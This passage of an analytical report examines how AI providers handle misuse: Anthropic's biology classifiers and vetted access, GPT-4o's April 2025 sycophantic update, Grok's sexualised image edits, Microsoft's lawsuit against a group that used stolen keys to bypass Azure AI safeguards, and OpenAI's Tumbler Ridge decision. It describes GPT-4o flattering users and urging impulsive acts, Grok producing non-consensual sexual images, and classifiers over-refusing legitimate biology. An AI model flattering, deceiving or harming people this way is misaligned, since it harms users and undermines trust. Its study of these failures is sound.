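The remaining two researchers worked on toxins in state-supported programmes. One used Claude to compile an atlas of venom toxins from many kinds of animal and then build software that could design improved versions. The stated goal was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but some of the molecules in the atlas could paralyse people. The other researcher redesigned toxins by computer and told Claude to be vague in progress reports about which bacterial toxin and viral proteins the work involved.

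Anthropic's classifier hardly interfered with either project. Anthropic says this was by design, because it built the classifier to stop novices from making known biological weapons, and these researchers were experts working on new compounds. The published tests of constitutional classifiers focus on the same threat and measure how hard it is to get an answer that the rules forbid. A classifier could pass every such test and still let the model help an expert whose questions the rules allow.

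### Judging a scientist's purpose

Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld their names, countries and the exact agents they studied, partly because it was uncertain about their aims. Withholding these details protects people who may have done nothing wrong, but it also prevents outside biologists from checking whether Anthropic judged the research correctly.

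Asking scientists what a project is for may not reveal its real purpose, even if they answer honestly. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most thought they were doing basic or defensive science because nobody had told them the programme's overall goal.

Investigators therefore have to rely partly on circumstances, such as who employs the scientist and whether the account uses a false identity. These clues often have innocent explanations, as when a journalist in Moscow uses a VPN. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

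The instruction to keep the toxins vague looks more suspicious, but it is weak evidence by itself because scientists also conceal details of unpublished work to keep rivals from copying it. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* reports that Anthropic considered the instruction inconsistent with writing up therapeutic work in good faith.

Anthropic could ban the venom and toxin researchers without establishing their intent, because they had broken its rule against using Claude from unsupported regions. Such a violation is much easier to establish than a plan to build a weapon, but it is a poor guide to danger. The rule would not have barred the same toxin research in a supported country, yet it bars a cancer researcher in an unsupported country from asking Claude to check a spreadsheet.

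### The cost to biologists

Wrongful refusals fall mostly on people whose work resembles the work a provider wants to stop. A refusal rate of 0.05 percent is low, but it is an average over all users, including those asking for recipes or help with code. If one conversation in a thousand concerned professional biology, the classifier could refuse half of them and still have an overall rate of 0.05 percent. Sharma and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2025, when their classifiers increased wrongful refusals more noticeably for chemistry-related questions.

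Fable 5 was a more extreme case. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* said at the launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. That average did not reflect biologists' experience, because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. The company knew this would frustrate legitimate users but thought that waiting for a more precise classifier would delay the model for everyone by weeks or months.

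On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had reduced biology-related switches from Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 5 by about 85 percent. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts on the changes, and retrained the classifier. People who asked Fable 5 about their symptoms or laboratory results were now much less likely to be switched.

Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier still generally flagged harmful research and dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends. But it did not publish how often the classifier missed such requests before and after the change. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from more accurate classification and how much from a more lenient standard.

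Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology or drug development. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A request from that project might look much like one from the researcher with the venom atlas.

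The safeguards may be keeping considerable abilities from biologists. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins to bind to 12 targets in the body, an early step in developing many medicines, and two outside organisations tested the designs. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15 percent. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, so Fable 5.1 can also do this work, but when a biologist who pays for it makes such a request, the classifiers pass the request to a weaker model.

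### Exemptions for vetted scientists

After the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for research, but keeps the restrictions in other fields. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September 2026. It runs a similar programme for computer security.

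Vetting can spare legitimate users from refusals meant for others, as with Shevlane's medical students. A laboratory that develops antivirals may routinely ask about a virus's resistance to drugs, even though the question may be unusual from a member of the public.

Confirming that someone is a real scientist would not have excluded the people in Anthropic's report, who were all working scientists. The bird flu researcher had a credible institution, and the orthopoxvirus application described a laboratory with high-containment facilities. Anthropic was worried partly because of the states behind some of this research, so its vetting has to assess the institution and the institution's government as well as the applicant's qualifications.

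A strict programme will therefore turn away some scientists because of where they work. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to include more domestic and international partners. Until access is extended to them, a vaccine researcher in Brazil faces the same restrictions as the general public.

Approved scientists could also misuse their access, or lose their passwords to someone who would. They would face fewer refusals than an ordinary user and might know better what to ask. This is a good reason to keep records of their conversations, but the records may put off the companies that most want to use the model, since a drug developer's questions can reveal what it hopes to patent.

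## Changing a model already in use: GPT-4o and Grok's image editing

Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier two months after releasing the model, and customers got the change without installing anything. A provider that runs its own model can change most of the service in the same way. It can replace the weights on its servers with a newly trained or older version, and edit the system prompt, the instructions its servers place before each user's request. It can also adjust its classifiers, switch off a feature such as image editing, or stop offering that feature in a particular country.

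Staff can rewrite a system prompt in an evening because it is only text, but the model doesn't always follow it. New weights can change the model's behavior more thoroughly, but they take longer to train and test.

Some companies that build products on a model avoid changes by pinning it, which means asking the provider for one dated version and using the same weights until the provider retires them. For example, an insurer that spent a month testing prompts for sorting claims into categories would have to test everything again if new weights sorted claims a little differently. An insurer that pins the old version misses any safety improvements in the new weights. But its requests still pass through the provider's servers, so the provider can put a new classifier in front of the old version. Someone running a downloaded copy gets neither the new weights nor the classifier unless they choose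 to install them.

### OpenAI takes back an update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The fault did not involve misuse, so the case shows how revising a model already in use works when no one is trying to get round the revision.

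The fault came from training. OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers, scoring these with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

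Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, but its other tests generally looked good. The small group of users who tried the update also seemed to like it, though whether users like a model is a poor measure of whether it flatters them. OpenAI launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not working as intended. Late that night, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. It did this over about 24 hours to keep the service stable, and finished about five days after the rollout began.

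OpenAI could move quickly because it still had the earlier version. It could remove the fault without first finding the cause, and it was still investigating when it published its explanation on 2 May.

However, central control had also spread the fault quickly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. A downloadable update would have spread more slowly, but some people would probably still be running the flattering version.

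Willison (2025) points out that ChatGPT used a custom version of GPT-4o. A business that had pinned a different version through the API would therefore have received neither the fault nor the correction.

### What people did with Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI had a more obvious problem with its chatbot Grok and took longer to deal with it. Users of X, the social network Musk also owns, can make requests to Grok's account in public posts. According to The Independent, X introduced a feature for altering real photos on 29 December 2025. People used it to undress the women and children in them or put them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results on X.

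The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January. It used AI to help sort a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sample, or 65 percent, counted as sexualised. A more conservative review by The New York Times (2026) estimated at least 1.8 million, or at least 41 percent of the posts it covered. It counted only images of women and covered nine days instead of eleven.

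With a random sample this large, chance alone would move CCDH's 65 percent by less than a percentage point. CCDH's definition of "sexualised" matters more, because it included people in underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* reports that CCDH did not look at the original photos or the prompts, or establish whether the subjects had consented. CCDH's total therefore includes adults who asked for a picture of themselves in a bikini, and doesn't show how many people Grok's users victimised.

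CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images sexualised children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes this as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which is firmer than the evidence allows. The estimate rests on roughly 100 sampled images, each representing about 231 in the total, so the true figure could easily be a fifth higher or lower. No provider should be making such images, but some of them, such as a schoolgirl's selfie that a user had altered to show her in a bikini, may not meet every country's legal definition of abuse material.

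AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) supports the general picture. The study analysed more than 20,000 Grok images and found people in minimal clothing in 53 percent of them. The researchers also checked 100 images by hand and got similar proportions. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* dates the posts in the study to between 25 December and 1 January, so the sample begins before X introduced the new feature and ends before most of CCDH's period.

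### Sixteen days to a block

This misuse was easy to notice because users made their requests in public and Grok's account posted the images. AI Forensics published its findings on 5 January. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X the same day and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users.

The restrictions then came in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | Where it applied |
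|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 January | Only paying users could use Grok's image feature | X |
| 14 January | Nobody could edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing | Grok's account on X |
| 14 January | Users could not generate images of real people in such clothing | Countries where those images are illegal |
| January | Users could not generate or view images of real people in revealing clothing | The standalone Grok service |
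| By October | Users could not make, view or share pornographic images, or have sexually explicit conversations with companion chatbots | The standalone Grok service in the UK |

Limiting Grok's image editing to paying users probably reduced the number of images and made the remaining users easier to trace, since payment details often identify a person. But anyone willing to pay could still edit a photo of a stranger to make them appear undressed.

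The block on 14 January, 16 days after the feature's launch, addressed the misuse directly. DW quotes X's safety team as saying that it applied to everyone, including paid subscribers. But The Washington Times (2026) noted that several reports suggested people could still make the edits. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* adds that Reuters had found Grok still producing sexualised images of people when users told it that the subjects had not consented. Even after a provider announces a change to every user, someone has to test whether it works.

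Revising the model also did not remove the images it had already made. On 15 January, 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X removed a post, people could open the image through its direct web address. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok's platform. X and xAI could delete images on their own servers, but not copies that people had saved.

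### Having the power and using it

Throughout, xAI had the control that Shevlane wanted developers to keep. It could have switched off image editing on the first day, and by CCDH's estimate each day of delay allowed about 270,000 more sexualised images.

The comparison with OpenAI's five-day reversal is slightly unfair, because OpenAI could restore a version that it knew worked, while xAI wanted to block one use of image editing and keep the rest, which is harder. But xAI could have withdrawn the whole feature while it built a better block. People who wanted to change the background of a holiday photo would have had to wait a week or two, which seems a minor inconvenience.

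xAI may have been unprepared as well as unwilling. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. She argues that xAI's guardrails "were removed, or never built, in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". That is an outsider's reading of the company's motives, but its public behaviour gives her some support. The Daily Aus reports that Musk at first joined in by reposting pictures of himself and others in bikinis, and when Ofcom opened its investigation he accused Britain of looking for an excuse for censorship.

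Understaffing doesn't excuse the delay, because the company decides how many people to hire. Besides keeping the weights private, a provider that wants to change a model quickly needs staff who watch for problems, tests that show whether a fix works, and someone with the authority to switch off a popular feature.

### Pressure from regulators

Governments reacted quickly at first. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, as The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Possible penalties include a fine of £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Mann's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (2026). In the most serious cases, Ofcom can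 also ask a court to block a site in Britain.

Nine months later, Ofcom had gathered its evidence but hadn't decided whether X had broken the law. Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*, published on 14 October, explains that a gap in the Online Safety Act prevented it from investigating images made in the standalone Grok service. xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, still restricted that service after discussions with Ofcom. This suggests that a regulator can get a provider to act without a formal finding, although xAI was also under pressure from others in January.

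The Commission's investigation was also still open in early December, according to Vergnolle. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess the risks of its service, but X did not mention Grok in any of its three annual reports. In one report, X acknowledged that people who share child abuse material work hard to evade controls, yet rated the spread of this material on its platform as a "low risk item". Vergnolle therefore doubts that Europe needs new rules more than it needs to enforce existing ones.

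A new European Union ban on AI systems that make sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, began to apply on 2 December 2026. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) explains that providers now need adequate technical safeguards before they put a system on the market. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The ban could make providers more willing to act, because it requires safeguards before the first image is made and those who wait risk a fine.

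The ban will be harder to apply to people who run their own image generators. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) say that most of the harm from sexual deepfakes occurs on small, often offshore sites, and want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models. They searched 200 such sites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament, and found 50 who were depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Eight of them, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. The audit covered only sites already known for such material, so it can't show how the harm there compares with the harm on X. The New York Times found that Grok's output over a few days exceeded the collections of sexualised deepfakes on other websites. Controlling a popular hosted model therefore seems worthwhile even though determined abusers have alternatives.

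### What users and researchers lose

Even a justified change can make a model worse for some users. The people who tried OpenAI's April update mostly liked it, so the rollback presumably took away something some users enjoyed. OpenAI accepted that one default personality couldn't suit everyone and said it would let users choose from several. This would help someone who wants a warmer or blunter chatbot, but the people most at risk from flattery may be the most likely to choose a flattering personality.

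Changing a model already in use can prevent researchers from repeating their experiments. A psychologist who had tested how GPT-4o responded to bad business plans that weekend in April, for example, could not have repeated the experiment in ChatGPT by Wednesday, because the model had the same name but different weights. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year and acknowledged that its release notes gave too little detail about what had changed. If a paper reports results for "GPT-4o" without a version or date, readers may therefore be unsure which model it tested.

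Pinning solves this only until the provider retires the version. A long notice period would help, since a company could test a replacement and a researcher could finish a study before losing the old version. But notice suits planned retirements better than emergencies. OpenAI could hardly have kept a harmful version in ChatGPT for another three months to give people time to prepare, and xAI owed no warning to people using Grok to undress strangers in photos.

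OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each launch, treat it as a reason to block the launch, and sometimes let volunteers try an update first. Better testing should mean fewer sudden reversals. Volunteers may not help much with detecting flattery, since earlier test users liked it, so OpenAI would need to give more weight to experts who say that something feels off.

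Bucknall and Trager recommend continued access to old versions of models. The flattering version of GPT-4o would be a good candidate, because researchers who want to detect sycophancy need a clear example of it. Letting vetted researchers use it wouldn't expose ChatGPT's ordinary users to it. An image editor that makes sexualised pictures of children is a much worse candidate, since every successful test could create another abusive image.

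## Punishment beyond a ban: Microsoft's lawsuit and the Tumbler Ridge account

Restricting Grok's image editing made further abuse harder, but it did not penalise anyone who had already used Grok to undress a stranger in a photo. To penalise misuse, a provider has to act against particular people. The table lists its options, roughly from mildest to most serious.

| Step | What happens | What the provider needs |
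|---|---|---|
| Warning | The provider tells the user which rule they broke | Signs of a breach and a working email address |
| Throttling | The provider lowers the account's usage limit | Signs of a breach |
| Suspension | The provider closes the account for a time | Records that a reviewer can check |
| Ban | The provider closes the account for good | A confirmed breach, and a way to recognise the user if they return |
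| Notice to other providers | Other companies search for the same user | Details that another company can match with its own records |
| Civil suit | A court orders the user to stop or to pay damages | Proof of what the user did and what it cost, and eventually a name |
| Report to the police | Officers decide whether to investigate | Grounds to suspect a crime or a danger, and enough information to find the person |

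A provider can take any of the first four steps on its own judgement. For the later steps it has to convince outsiders, who can see the user's conversations only if the provider kept them and hands them over.

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models for businesses on its cloud service, Azure. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), employees may review conversations that its automated monitoring flags. If they confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who typically gets a chance to explain or fix the problem unless the abuse is severe or repeated. A customer who does neither may lose access.

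Microsoft stores requests and answers for up to 30 days to make this possible. Customers with sensitive data can apply to have the monitoring switched off, and Microsoft then stores none of their conversations. If one of these customers misused a model, Microsoft would still know whose account it was but would have little evidence of their requests to show a court.

### Suing people without knowing their names

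In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using API keys stolen from its customers to make images that its rules forbid. The keys came from several companies, including some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The group responsible, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, also sold access. The group and its buyers made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. The security news site teiss reports evidence that the group also targeted other AI providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

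According to *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, a post by Masada, a Microsoft lawyer, the company revoked the group's access and strengthened its safeguards. But Microsoft couldn't identify the culprits from its account records, because their requests came in under the names of customers they had stolen from. Banning the accounts used to make the images would have punished those customers.

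Microsoft therefore sued ten people it could not yet name. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* dates the complaint to 19 December 2024. A federal judge in Virginia authorised the company to seize a website the group relied on, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Masada said the seizure would help Microsoft gather evidence about who ran the scheme and how it made money.

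The lawsuit was therefore part of the investigation as well as a punishment. In February 2025, Microsoft asked to amend its complaint to name four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group in which some people created the tools, others supplied them to customers, and the customers made the images.

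Microsoft's main claim is under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers breaking into computers. Microsoft must show a loss of at least $5,000 in a year, and it cites months of work by its staff and lawyers and the value of the service taken. It also relies on federal copyright, trademark and organised crime laws, and on Virginia law about interfering with property and contracts. It wants damages and a court order to stop the defendants.

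These claims mostly concern how the defendants gained access and the losses this caused Microsoft. Microsoft is suing three of the unnamed defendants even though they apparently made nothing that broke its content rules. The case is therefore a poor guide to what a provider could do about a customer who makes forbidden images through a properly paid account. That customer would have broken a contract, but it would be harder to argue that they had accessed the service without authorization.

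Most of the group's members were abroad, so Microsoft had to explain why a court in Virginia could hear the case. One reason it gave was that the group used web addresses ending in .org and .net, and the organisations that manage those endings are based in Reston, Virginia. Seizing a website is a popular remedy partly because a court can give orders to a company in Reston wherever the website's owner lives, while collecting damages from someone in Iran would be much harder.

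The suit has led to seizures and the naming of people involved, but there is no sign yet of further punishment. To avoid complications if prosecutors opened a criminal case, Microsoft dropped its claims against a person in Illinois but kept the right to bring them again. In February 2025 it was preparing to refer members of the group to law enforcement in the United States and elsewhere. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its operations with entries up to June 2026, mentions no arrest, judgment or payment in this case.

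The same list does include punishments in other cases. Microsoft seized the websites of Fake ONNX, a group that sold phishing kits, and 15 months later an Egyptian court sentenced several members to two to three years in prison and fines of about $30,000. Those punishments depended on a court in Egypt that was willing to act.

### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge attacker

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that she also injured about 25 people.

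OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Its abuse detection had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). Israel National News, relaying The Wall Street Journal, says she had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. Roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the Canadian police, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson is a law firm acting against OpenAI, but The Wall Street Journal's account also describes a disagreement among staff.

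OpenAI's leaders decided not to tell the police. The Republic, an American newspaper, reports that the company referred users to law enforcement only if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI said it had found no credible or imminent planning.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting, as the force confirmed in MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). By then the attacker had got round the ban with a second account. OpenAI discovered that account only when the police announced her name, according to CP24 (2026).

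The word "imminent" in OpenAI's rule probably mattered a great deal. The attack was still eight months away, so OpenAI may have applied the rule correctly and still missed the danger. The rule works better for a user who describes what they will do tonight than for one whose interest in violence lasts for months. A ban makes the second kind of user harder to assess, because the provider can no longer follow what they say unless it recognises their next account.

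Later in February, OpenAI wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the police would have heard about the account if the "immediate steps" it was now taking had been in place earlier. OpenAI had decided not to report the same conversations in June 2025, so its new threshold is presumably lower. It is easy to make this claim about a known killer, but harder to say how many harmless users the same rule would send to the police.

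OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later published a letter apologising to the town for not reporting the account.

### Canada's response and the lawsuits

In April 2026, victims and their relatives filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in a federal court in California. In September, teachers, students and a principal who had been at the school also sued. Chiang (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* that the plaintiffs want damages, measures to prevent another attack, and all of OpenAI's internal documents about its decision.

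Those documents could settle an important disagreement. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI's system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning" and that a safety team recommended telling the police, but company leaders overruled it. They say Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was responsible for the decision. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. OpenAI misapplied its threshold if the conversations contained a plan for an attack, but the threshold itself is the problem if they contained only violent scenarios.

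The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the September lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation. The province has since sued OpenAI and Altman too, according to Point.md's *Autoritățile din Columbia Britanică au dat în judecată OpenAI*, a Romanian-language report based on the BBC's. The province wants compensation for costs that include medical care and a new school, and a court order making OpenAI change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence.

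In mid-September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the lawsuits brought by victims and families (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Its lawyers argue that any case belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). If the court agrees, it could end the Californian cases without deciding whether OpenAI should have called the police.

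### Should a provider have to tell the police?

The argument for a duty to report is that a provider may be the only one to see a warning. A ban protects the provider's service but not the people the user might attack. In this case, OpenAI's employees had already read the conversations, so the company could have told the police without monitoring its users more closely.

The police also had information that OpenAI lacked. Israel National News reports that officers had visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. If OpenAI had reported the several days of gun violence scenarios, an officer who knew this history might have judged them much more serious than OpenAI did. But the police already had plenty of warning signs, so it is uncertain whether one more would have led them to prevent the attack.

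The main argument against a broad duty to report is that it would produce too many false reports. Suppose a provider bans 2,000 users a year over violent conversations, and one of them will go on to attack someone. Reporting every ban would send the police 1,999 reports about people who were writing a thriller, making a bad joke or having a terrible week. Each report could send armed officers to a family's home. If the police checked each report only briefly to avoid this, they might miss the future attacker.

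OpenAI raised a related concern after the shooting. Edelson, criticizing the company, quotes it as saying that referring users too often could cause "distress" to a young person if officers turned up unannounced. Although distress does seem minor beside eight deaths, most of the young people referred would never have hurt anyone. A teenager with frightening thoughts may tell a chatbot because she can't face telling a person, and she may tell nobody if she expects the chatbot to alert the police.

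Therapists have long faced a similar conflict. In 1976, California's Supreme Court held that they must take reasonable care to protect someone their patient seriously threatens. But a therapist has met the patient and can ask more questions before deciding. An investigator at an AI company has a transcript from a stranger, and may not know the stranger's age or whether they own a gun.

Lawsuits alone are a bad way to settle how much a provider should report. The families of people killed can sue over a missed warning and use the provider's logs to help prove what it knew. A person whom the provider wrongly reported may never find out why the police came. Providers that fear lawsuits therefore have a reason to report too much. They also have a reason to monitor users less closely, since it is harder to blame a company for ignoring a threat it never saw.

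A narrow legal duty to report threats would probably work better than reporting nothing or reporting every ban. It could apply when a trained reviewer finds a serious threat against a particular person or place, even if no attack is imminent. The law could protect providers that make honest mistakes, and let a mental health team respond first when there is no immediate danger. Lawmakers would also have to decide which countries' police should receive the reports, because some governments treat peaceful protest as a violent threat.

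This rule would still miss some attackers. It might not have covered the Tumbler Ridge conversations if they never mentioned a school or a victim.

### What a wrongly punished user can do

The harm from a mistake depends on the sanction. A mistaken warning wastes a few minutes of the user's time, while a mistaken ban can make a student lose their saved conversations or stop a company's product from working. People whom a provider wrongly sues may face large legal bills, but they at least see the accusation and can answer it in court. Someone it wrongly reports to the police may not know about the report.

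Azure's business customers usually get to explain themselves before they lose access, but ordinary users may have less protection. AI Dungeon, for example, automatically banned some players for text that the model had written. A user whose appeal fails can complain publicly or move to a competitor, but a lawsuit would usually cost far more than the account was worth.

Users need to know roughly what they are accused of to make a useful appeal. Providers have some reason to be vague, because a detailed explanation also shows real offenders what to avoid next time. They could still give the rule and the date of the conversation, and have a different reviewer check the decision. A customer whose key had been stolen could then point out that the requests came at three in the morning from a country where the customer has no staff.

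Deleting conversations quickly protects users' privacy but can make it harder for them to appeal a ban. If a provider deletes conversations after 30 days and a user learns of the ban after six weeks, the evidence that would clear them may be gone. A provider should keep the records it based a ban on until the time for appealing has passed.

Outsiders also need figures to judge how often providers make mistakes. The most useful would be the numbers of bans, appeals, successful appeals and police reports. OpenAI's October 2026 report on influence operations left out even the number of bans, and Anthropic's study of 832 banned hacking accounts didn't cover whether any of the bans were mistaken.

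Even good figures on appeals wouldn't show exactly how many bans were mistaken. Suppose a provider bans 100,000 accounts, 5,000 users appeal and 500 succeed. The provider has reversed 10 percent of the appealed bans but only 0.5 percent of all bans. The true share of mistaken bans is probably higher than 0.5 percent, because many innocent users won't bother to appeal, but it could be well below 10 percent if users with a good case are the most likely to appeal.

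### Whether sanctions deter anyone

Microsoft says its action against Storm-2139 had a "powerful deterrent impact" on the group's members, citing what happened after the court papers became public. Members speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, and several people Microsoft suspected of being members emailed its lawyers to blame others. Some members also published the lawyers' names, personal details and photographs.

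This shows that the lawsuit frightened some of them and made them trust each other less, which has some value, but not that they stopped. Microsoft's posts don't give figures for how many stolen keys were used on Azure before and after the lawsuit. In *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, a post on his blog Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the suit a positive move but added that he was "not sure this will matter in the end".

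An older case has better figures. Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam, created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold them to other criminals. Microsoft says that seizing the group's websites and other infrastructure reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60 percent. But according to Cahill (2024), the law firm that represented Microsoft, the defendants violated a court order by rebuilding their marketplace at a new web address. The fall in sign-ups therefore probably came from the seizure, since the threat of punishment evidently did not stop the group's leaders.

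Losing access deters determined offenders even less. In a May 2026 ruling described by internetcases, a New York court noted that criminals had carried on after Microsoft revoked more than 200 certificates they had used to make harmful software look trustworthy. The court treated this as a reason to let Microsoft seize their web address. Banned users of AI models have also come back, including the operator of the platform for virologists and the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

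Studies of crime generally find that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. If that holds for AI misuse, a provider that identifies most offenders and gives each a modest penalty may deter more people than one that occasionally wins a large lawsuit. People who use stolen keys don't expect anyone to learn their names, so Microsoft's decision to name four defendants could worry similar groups even if none of the four ever pays damages.

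The threat of punishment does little to deter someone who plans to die in the attack. Reporting such a person is still useful because the police might intervene first. A provider could learn more about deterring ordinary offenders by comparing how many return when it only closes their accounts with how many return when it also tells them it has referred them to the police.

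## Admitting only vetted users: Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's cyber programme

Bans and lawsuits follow misuse, but a provider can also decide in advance who may use a dangerous capability. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this for hacking in 2026, because their models had become good at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use) and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of those flaws).

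### The same request from both sides

Refusals work badly for hacking because defenders and attackers ask for the same things. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user might want to repair the code or to break into a company that runs it, but a good answer would be the same in both cases. Defenders also need exploits. A bank with 500 suspected flaws in its system may have to attack a copy of it to find out which are dangerous.

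A provider that refuses all such requests therefore hinders the people who fix software. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how three versions of one model respond to requests involving a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declines to write a working demonstration of the flaw and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a website runs an affected version. The version for verified defenders writes the demonstration and a vulnerable server for testing it. If the user asks for a tool to try it on a live website, that version also declines, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for specialists, builds it.

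Using that tool may be a crime or a routine security test, depending on who owns the website and whether they agreed to its use. The request doesn't include this information, so OpenAI tries to establish who the user is before deciding how much the model should refuse.

### Testing Mythos Preview on a simulated network

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

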